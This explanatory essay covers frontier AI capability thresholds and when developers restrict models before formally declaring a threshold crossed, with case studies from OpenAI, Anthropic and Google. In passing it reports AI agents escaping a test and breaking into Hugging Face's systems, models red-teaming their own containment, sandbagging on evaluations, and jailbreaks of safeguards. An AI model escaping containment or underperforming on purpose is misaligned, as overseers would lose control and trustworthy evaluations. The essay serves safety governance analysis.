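# Restricting AI capabilities before a risk threshold is formally declared

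## Capability thresholds and what it means to declare one crossed

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, although it had not yet found that the model had crossed the highest cyber threshold in its safety rules. After tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had crossed it, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The slowdown was to last until the right safeguards were in place, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Whether a developer or regulator should restrict a model at that point or wait for a formal finding depends first on what these thresholds and findings are.

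Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name the dangerous abilities a company tests for, the level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. That level, which the developer defines in advance, is called a capability threshold. A developer declares a threshold crossed when it formally finds that a model has reached it. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea in 2023, surveyed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine contain capability thresholds. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

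### Why developers set the level in advance

A capability threshold is based on an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer waits. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. His example is a model that could stand in for a human expert and walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The "if" is met when a malicious person with the model's advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. After that, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot do both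 should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the ability is near, so the idea included some action before the threshold is crossed from early on.

Setting a capability threshold in advance lets people with different forecasts agree on a commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both accept it, since the second person expects it to require little more than some testing. The threshold also gives testers something definite to look for and security teams something to plan towards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a further reason to set limits early, which is that doing so leaves a company less room for motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The paper makes this argument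 about limits on risk, but it seems to hold for limits on capability as well.

The "then" part of these commitments has loosened since 2024, at least at one company. Karnofsky had described Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as committed to pausing deployment and development where its safeguards required it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a critic's charge that the third version of the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, abandons its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. The policy itself gives this charge some support. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to following on its own.

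### Compute, capability and risk

Regulators and developers have set thresholds using three different quantities. One is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Developers can easily measure compute and can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

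A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries use such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

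A capability threshold refers to what a model can do, but people want to limit risk, which also depends on how the model is deployed. A model that can design a weapon is far more dangerous on a public website than on an isolated machine, although its capability is the same in both places. But applying a risk threshold requires estimating the probability of a kind of catastrophe with little or no history, and that probability depends on how many people would attempt it and how well the safeguards would hold. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates highly unreliable for AI. They also worry that a hard limit on estimated risk would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Capability is easier to measure, because testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds.

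Koessler and colleagues (2024) recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is too much, then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm and identifies the ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to proceed. Because the threshold is a proxy for risk, its reliability depends on the argument connecting the ability to the harm. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the capability thresholds companies had set kept risk to an acceptable level.

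The wording of a threshold helps determine whether a model has crossed it. METR reproduces the thresholds that companies have set for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's lower threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with basic technical training to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold is enough uplift to low- to medium-resourced actors to produce additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. (Uplift is the extra success a person gains at a harmful task by using the model.) Because it refers to "expected harm", Google DeepMind's threshold partly measures risk as well as capability. The baseline also matters, because a new model that adds almost nothing to last year's models may still add a great deal to the tools of 2021. A company that measured only against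 last year's models could greatly increase capabilities over several small steps without ever crossing its own threshold.

OpenAI defines two capability levels, and the difference between them recurs throughout the debate on early restriction. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as able to amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as able to open unprecedented new ones. Models at High need sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, and models at Critical also need them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. For deployment purposes, the company can correct a mistaken judgment about High until just before launch. At Critical, the danger may be present during training, before anyone has finished testing the model.

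### From a test result to a declaration

Testers begin with quick tests that need few resources. They may ask the model chemistry or biology questions that are deliberately set below the level of ability the threshold describes. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. If it does well, the testers have to look further, because a good score doesn't establish that it would be one.

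To settle whether a model helps novices make and release a biological weapon, researchers would have to give novices a modest budget, basic equipment and the model, ask them to do it, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody will run that experiment, but Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes ways to approximate it. Participants can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, watch where the novices need help, and build automated tests from the transcripts. Studies with laboratory work are expensive and take months, and a company may want to release the model sooner.

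Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with better software around it, and people who later misuse the model will have plenty of time to discover this. A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model memorised similar problems during training and would fail on a new one. Developers can allow for some of this error by acting when tests show that a model is near the threshold, which leaves a warning margin before it is crossed.

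Before a company declares a threshold crossed, experts have to judge whether success on the proxy tasks in its tests would carry over to the real task. An internal body then weighs the evidence and recommends a response, someone with authority decides, and the company publishes the result, usually with the model's release documents. Along the way, the company can express different degrees of certainty. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By August 18, it had "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" that level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the threshold met on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the released model listed the finding first among its safety points.

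### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns its oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, which recommends safeguards to OpenAI Leadership for a final decision. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, also has an oversight role. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside users. The post is less definite about who takes part, saying that the advisory group "may" review the determinations and that the board committee may oversee them.

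These rules are changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by mid-August, but OpenAI later declared Astra Critical under the existing version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring the company to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A framework to codify this was still in preparation at the time. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document from May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European law and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

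Anthropic also decides for itself whether its models and research have crossed a threshold. An outside organisation, METR, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and had access to the unredacted text. In early November, the company was considering further policy changes to keep humans in control of frontier development, according to Elbadil's Arabic-language report on Anthropic's amended prospectus (2026). Google DeepMind likewise assesses its own models against its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Its 2024 framework, as Karnofsky pointed out, left the company to choose the safeguards for each level case by case. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for some accountability, internal or external. But each of these three companies both decides whether a threshold has been crossed and has to pay for the safeguards and accept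 the delay if it has.

### What a declaration sets in motion

To prevent dangerous uses of a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and restrict who can use which functions. They may also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. The usual way to break these protections is a jailbreak, a pattern of prompts that gets the model to comply anyway, so developers hire people or build automated systems to find jailbreaks first. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built such a system and had met its goal of matching or exceeding what the participants in its public bounty programme could find together. The goal applied to its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. These safeguards also affect legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards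 on Astra might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the environment in which it runs. Anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, which makes the safeguards on use useless. The environment became a separate concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It describes sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the computer underneath, and network barriers around the whole cluster. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape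 this containment.

Refusals and access rules do little about a model that is still in training and has no outside users. During that period, a developer has to rely mostly on isolation, monitoring and weight security, or else slow the training down. A precautionary restriction, meaning a limit that a developer imposes before a threshold is declared crossed, can use either kind of measure.

### Declared, predicted and actual

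Anthropic's latest declaration shows that a company can declare a threshold crossed based on a forecast. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at baseline. The company can meet this threshold should it "observe or expect" such a doubling. On November 10, 2026, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. The day before, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner observes that the two statements are compatible because the report covers a single model, while the filing covers where the company's research is going. But readers cannot weigh the forecasts behind the filing because Anthropic withheld some of them as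 confidential.

It was also unclear whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an August report, the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

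A declared risk is a finding that a developer makes under a procedure it stated beforehand. That procedure may allow forecasts as evidence, as Anthropic's does. A predicted risk is a probability that a model has crossed a threshold or soon will, and people with the same test results can disagree about that probability. Both can differ from what the model can actually do. A model may have had an ability for months before anyone elicited it, or it may lack one that its developer has declared.

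## Three grounds for acting before a declaration

A developer can have three grounds for restricting a model before declaring a threshold crossed. It may have a forecast that a future model will cross the threshold. It may have a warning, which means that an existing model has passed a test the developer deliberately set below the threshold. Or it may be unable to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, because its tests no longer show that the model is safely below it.

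The public tends to hear all three grounds as "the model might be dangerous", but they rest on different evidence. If progress in AI slowed sharply next year, that would weaken a forecast about next year's model but not a warning about a model already running. If testers found that a model had memorised the answers to a test, a warning based on that test would lose its support, but the developer might still have no good evidence that the model was below the threshold.

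### Forecasts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a forecast as grounds for acting. It calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability, just as it does for models that have already reached it. It also prescribes halting development at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, though it is unclear whether the halt covers a model that is only forecast to reach that level. When a model appears likely to cross either the High or the Critical threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal determination.

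Most leading developers probably expect some future model to cross some threshold, so a forecast has to be more specific than that to justify a restriction. It should specify the training run, the threshold, a probability and a date. OpenAI's clause has no minimum probability or time limit and does not identify who makes the forecast, so the company is largely free to decide when the clause applies.

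METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, sets out the procedure in more detail. The developer works out scaling laws, which relate training compute to test scores, and uses them to estimate how much compute would take its models past each threshold. A named team sends periodic forecasts to the chief executive and the staff, and the developer consults an outside auditor every three to six months. Once its models are no longer safely behind the frontier, the developer must also write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before it scales up a leading model. The case must show that the next round of training will not pass a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the case. The developer needs a forecast that the model will stay below the threshold before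 it can proceed, whereas OpenAI's clause takes effect only after someone forecasts a crossing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A forecast based mainly on perplexity could therefore fail to predict that a model will pass a limit through better reasoning.

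Several things can cancel a forecast. The developer may drop the training run or make it much smaller, or the trend behind the estimate may flatten. Most often, the developer will finish training the model, and testers can then examine it directly. If good tests place it well below the threshold, the forecast was wrong and the restriction has lost its basis. A forecast should also lapse on its date unless the developer renews it with new evidence, because otherwise a forecast that the threshold is near could justify a restriction indefinitely.

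Some developers have written the forecast into the threshold itself, as Anthropic did with its "observe or expect" wording on AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is similar. A model can meet it by being a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It can also meet it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator. A developer that acts on the leading indicator is acting on a declaration, even if the acceleration it fears has not yet happened.

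### Warnings

Most tests for dangerous abilities are easier than the task people worry about, so a developer can act on a high score before the ability is clearly present. To rely on that score as a warning, the developer's testers have to show that the model passed a particular test, that there is some reason to connect the test with the threshold, and that the developer set the pass mark beforehand, since a mark chosen after seeing the score gives little warning.

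Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations of this kind, and calls the score that triggers a response an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one in 2025. Under the company's 2024 framework, as quoted in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model reaches an alert threshold before its safeguards are ready, Google DeepMind may put development or deployment on hold, or it may instead add other protocols, such as a more precise early warning evaluation. A more precise test is often the sensible response to a warning, but a developer could keep revising the test until the model no longer reached the threshold, so it would be better to name the follow-up test in advance.

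METR's template has two levels of warning before the threshold. The earlier warnings, called pre-hazard thresholds, are scores on cheap public benchmarks. One example is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.4%. METR leaves the pass mark blank but advises setting it significantly below both scores. Exceeding it is therefore only weak evidence of danger, so the developer just moves on to more intensive evaluations.

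The template also asks developers to publish two more numbers for each hazardous ability. The early warning threshold is the score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the ability. The hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. The gap between the two is a warning margin, and publishing both numbers would let outsiders see how wide it is.

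Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, proposes a finer scale in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). The paper defines precursory capabilities as smaller skills that a model needs in order to have a dangerous ability, and arranges them in zones, from basic skills to those just short of a "red line". Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as they identified it, and the institutes would alert one another. Companies could also attach safeguards to individual skills, giving them several triggers instead of the one they have now.

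As with the quick tests, though, precursory capabilities are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at showing that it is close, because a model that has one necessary skill may lack the others. They give a useful early warning only if models tend to acquire the skills in a known order and with some time between them. If a new model gained the last four skills at once, regulators would have no extra time to respond.

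A warning can be cancelled by evidence that the model memorised the test, or by the model's failure on a harder and more realistic test after serious elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allows a modest response while the question is unsettled. If a model were just below the threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to a smaller step than usual until the next level of safeguards was in place.

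### How wide the warning margin should be

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. How large a margin has to be depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, how long safeguards take to build, and how much ability the tests miss:

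trigger = threshold − growth × (time between tests + time to build safeguards) − ability missed by weak elicitation

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is a score of 100, and the developer's best model gains 4 points a month. The developer tests every 3 months and needs 6 months to build the safeguards. Weak elicitation may miss up to 10 points. The trigger is then 100 − 4 × (3 + 6) − 10 = 54.

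To see why the trigger has to be so low, suppose the best model scores 53, just below it. Its real ability may already be 63. By the next test, three months later, real ability has reached 75, and the developer starts work on safeguards. These take another six months, by which time real ability is 99. A trigger of 60 would have left the developer for a few weeks with a model above the threshold and no safeguards for it.

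The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations on the same invented case show. Each allows 10 points for weak elicitation.

| Growth (points a month) | Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 54 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 34 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 58 |
| 4 | 3 | 24 | −18 |

If growth doubles to 8 points a month, the trigger falls to 18, and almost every model a leading developer builds would set it off. At 10 points a month, the trigger falls to zero and every model sets it off. The warning then no longer helps anyone decide which models to restrict, and amounts to a standing duty to have the safeguards ready.

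Testing every month instead of every three raises the trigger from 18 to 34. Having most of the safeguards ready beforehand, so that only one month's work remains, raises it to 58. In this example, preparation does more than frequent testing to spare harmless models. The last row uses an estimate from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. With two years of work to do, the trigger is negative even at the slower rate of growth, so no test score would be low enough to justify waiting, and the developer should already have started.

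Work on safeguards has to begin at the trigger of 54, but the developer need not restrict the model that early. A company can cut off outside access in a day, so the formula for that step can leave out building time, which gives a trigger of 100 − 4 × 3 − 10 = 78. A developer that used 54 for both would restrict some models that were still as much as 24 points below the threshold after allowing for weak elicitation and three more months of growth.

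The formula assumes steady growth and a single score that tracks the dangerous ability. If ability jumps, as Stelling and colleagues fear it may, a margin based on the average rate will be too narrow. The formula also allows only for tests that understate ability. Memorised answers inflate the score and make false alarms more common, and a wider margin would add to them.

### Failure to rule out

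Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had to show that each notably more capable model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the stronger safeguards and test whether the model needed the next level of safeguards too.

The case had four parts. Anthropic had to argue that it had mapped the most likely and consequential ways someone could cause harm with the ability. It needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get useful results from a version of the model without safety training. It also had to estimate how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible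 Scaling Officer judged whether the case was good enough. If they decided to deploy, they shared the decision and the evidence with the board first.

This rule shifts the burden of proof from showing that a model is dangerous to showing that it is below the threshold. Suppose test results establish neither that a new model has crossed the threshold nor that it is well below. A developer that restricts models only after a declaration would release this one, while Anthropic's rule would restrict it. The two rules give the same answer when the evidence is clear in either direction.

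Restrictions can therefore begin without positive evidence of danger. Anthropic's case could fail because a laboratory study was unfinished, testers had too little time for elicitation, or an expert thought of a route to harm that no test covered. None of these would be a sign that the model could help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote, which allows for "a substantial period" when models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. It applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this ground in 2025. OpenAI's finding on Astra was more mixed, because the model's strong performance in preliminary evaluations stopped OpenAI from ruling out Critical capability.

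The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it gives the developer a reason to test carefully. The developer controls the model, the testing budget and the release date. If a restriction requires proof of danger, a company that tests carelessly will find less and face fewer restrictions. Requiring evidence that the model is below the threshold before release means that careless testing delays the company's own product instead. The same reasoning applies when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's framework addresses this with elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

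However, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and it gets harder as models improve. METR's template relies on prerequisite tasks that the model robustly cannot do. Early models fail many of these tasks, but once a model passes all the cheap ones, only slow and expensive studies can show that it is below the threshold. A developer may spend years unable to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, even if it never does. METR's template nevertheless has the developer put the required safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can.

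Anthropic narrowed the rule by limiting what it had to prove. A model needed the full assessment only if it represented a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic could also order an assessment at its discretion. In the assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, without accounting for surprising advances in technique. These limits are sensible, but they left a lot to the company's own judgment. Stelling and colleagues found similar discretion across the twelve company frameworks they scored, most of which use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. An outsider would find it hard to show that a developer had wrongly judged its own case sufficient.

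This ground applies until someone makes a successful case that the model is below the threshold. Several months without incident after release are not enough, unless people were seriously trying to misuse the model during that time and failing. More evidence can also show that the model is above the threshold, as happened when OpenAI studied Astra further and declared it Critical. The safeguards then stay in place with a stronger justification.

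An early warning often leaves a developer unable to rule out that its model has crossed the risk threshold. While the model scores below the early warning threshold, the developer can easily argue that it is safe. Once the model reaches that threshold, the developer can no longer argue this unless a harder test replaces the first. Even without a warning, a developer may be unable to rule out a crossing, for example when no good test exists.

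### Two hard cases

Suppose a model scores below the threshold when its developer tests it, and a few months later somebody gives it better software tools that push it past that level. If those tools were already available at the time of the test, the testers under-elicited the model and missed a crossing. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the tools did not exist yet, the test result was correct, and the developer needed a forecast about the tools. A forecast therefore has to cover the model together with the tools it is likely to have, and should not wait for the next training run.

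Anthropic's 2025 policy made an allowance for this, but only for techniques available to a moderately resourced group, and the company admitted that estimating such effects was very difficult. Both Anthropic and METR also call for a new assessment after six months, even if nobody has retrained the model. OpenAI reassesses a model when it changes how people can access it, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it or by publishing its weights. Publishing the weights is the harder problem, because other people can keep improving the model and the developer cannot recall it after a later test. The allowance would then have to cover years of other people's work on eliciting the model's capabilities.

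The other hard case is a model that passes every quick test but fails the realistic ones. It answers biology questions better than experts, but there is no evidence that it helps a novice in a laboratory. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives a reason to expect such models. Good information may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because people also need laboratory facilities and dangerous materials. The brief therefore recommends using the common biosafety threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards.

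There is certainly a warning about this model, but whether the developer can rule out a crossing depends on why the model has passed no realistic test. If nobody has run one, the developer cannot rule it out, and a policy like Anthropic's would require the stronger safeguards. If researchers ran a good one, with enough novices, time and elicitation, and the model gave the novices no meaningful help, that is real evidence that the model is below the threshold. It should outweigh the quick tests, which were only proxies for this result. One such study would probably not be enough, though. The Frontier Model Forum considers a single evaluation unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but adds that the field does not yet know which combination is sufficient. Until a developer decides what evidence would be enough, it can start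 a restriction on this ground without being able to say what would end it.

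## What developers restricted before declaring, and how it ended

Developers have restricted models without a declaration since at least 2019. The cases differ a good deal in the evidence for the restriction and in how much it limited users. Few ended with a clear answer about what the model could do.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. The company had no capability thresholds at the time. It held back the larger versions because it expected some people to use fluent machine-written text for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

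In February OpenAI did not know whether readers would believe the model's text, whether software could detect it, or whether anyone would misuse it. By November it had partial answers. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it lifted the restriction.

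The evidence on misuse came from the smaller versions, which were also less useful to anyone planning it. Two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica of the full model in August, so by November OpenAI was not withholding much. The fears about GPT-2 did not come true in those nine months, but it is hard to call the model a false alarm because OpenAI had not defined a dangerous level of ability beforehand to compare it with.

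### Claude Opus 4, 2025

Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model before it knew how capable that model would be. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company had released all its models under the second level, ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below that threshold to stay under ASL-2. But it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come near the threshold soon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and wanted to start finding their faults early.

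When Claude Opus 4 was ready in May, Anthropic had another reason to act, because it could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed alongside it, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold, so Anthropic kept it under ASL-2. This comparison supports the rule, because a company that was simply cautious about every new model would have restricted both.

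The restriction was mild for most users, who could still use Opus 4. Anthropic added classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons, and let some vetted customers apply for exemptions. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, and someone would probably notice.

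Anthropic did not know at launch whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it warned that determining this takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. It continued testing and wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

By September 2026, Anthropic had a threshold called CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model, the company judged that the model had this ability. CB-1 closely resembles the 2025 threshold, though the wording differs, so the finding confirms the forecast Anthropic made after Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its models would soon cross that threshold. It does not show whether Opus 4 had already crossed it sixteen months earlier, and Anthropic had little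 practical reason to find out once newer models needed the safeguards anyway.

The same kind of doubt has since arisen about the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns a model that could functionally replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the company revised its threshold for novel weapons in the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold, and released the public version with the biological safeguards it already had. In November, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

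The evidence on Mythos 5.2 included a trial in which teams worked on two demanding scientific scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but wants the company to say what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, which seems fair. In 2025 doubt about a threshold was enough to bring in stronger safeguards, but under the policy Anthropic rewrote in 2026, a model can evidently stay below CB-2 while some doubt remains.

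### Precautionary ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI followed a similar sequence in biology a few weeks after Anthropic. In June 2025 it forecast that its models were approaching the High threshold. It announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls, according to what it wrote about Astra a year later. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI activated the safeguards for that level while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

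In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution for cyberattacks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI released both products to the public but used refusals, classifiers and monitoring to restrict what people could do with them.

Neither precaution has a clear ending. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February, and by August it described GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed at" the High threshold. This was a finding rather than a precaution, but it again concerned a successor. OpenAI has said it "treated" the February model "as" High, which leaves open whether that model ever reached the threshold.

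This is probably to be expected when a precautionary rating and a declaration trigger the same safeguards. The developer can sell the product either way, and finding out definitively whether the model has reached the threshold would take months of testing. The answer matters mainly to outsiders who want to assess the developer's judgment.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025. In testing, the model passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google did not find that it had reached the full threshold, which is significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut the attacker's costs to a tenth or less. But Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the model card, in which Google stated that it had "accelerated our mitigation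 efforts" and was preparing a response plan.

Google therefore used the warning to prepare and kept the preview available, as its framework allowed. Whether this was the right choice depends on how soon the revisions came and how quickly the safeguards were ready, and the statement in the model card does not settle either question. Newman and colleagues object less to the choice than to the fact that Google alone set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and chose the response, which they find chilling.

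Gemini is still a useful comparison for Opus 4. Both had done notably better than earlier models on tests of a dangerous ability, and neither developer had found that its model crossed the risk threshold. Anthropic had spent the preceding months building safeguards and could apply them at launch, while Google was still speeding up work on its own.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for people who defend important software and infrastructure. This staged access was a far heavier restriction than the one on Opus 4, because the public could not use the model at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches'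 *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, reports his claim.

The limits do not seem to have been based on a capability threshold. When Anthropic launched the successor models in June, it said it worried that people could use abilities "in areas like cybersecurity" to cause serious damage (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). But its September system card reported cyber tests separately from the policy's risk categories, which covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and alignment. Anthropic's most restrictive release of the period was therefore probably a direct judgment about misuse. If so, the model had no threshold to cross, and no declaration could have confirmed the decision.

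Much of the uncertainty was about the safeguards. Anthropic already considered the model very strong at cyber tasks, but to release it widely, it needed classifiers that would stop attackers without blocking too many other users. On June 9 it released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available to a small group. Anthropic set Fable's safeguards conservatively so it could release the model quickly, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests.

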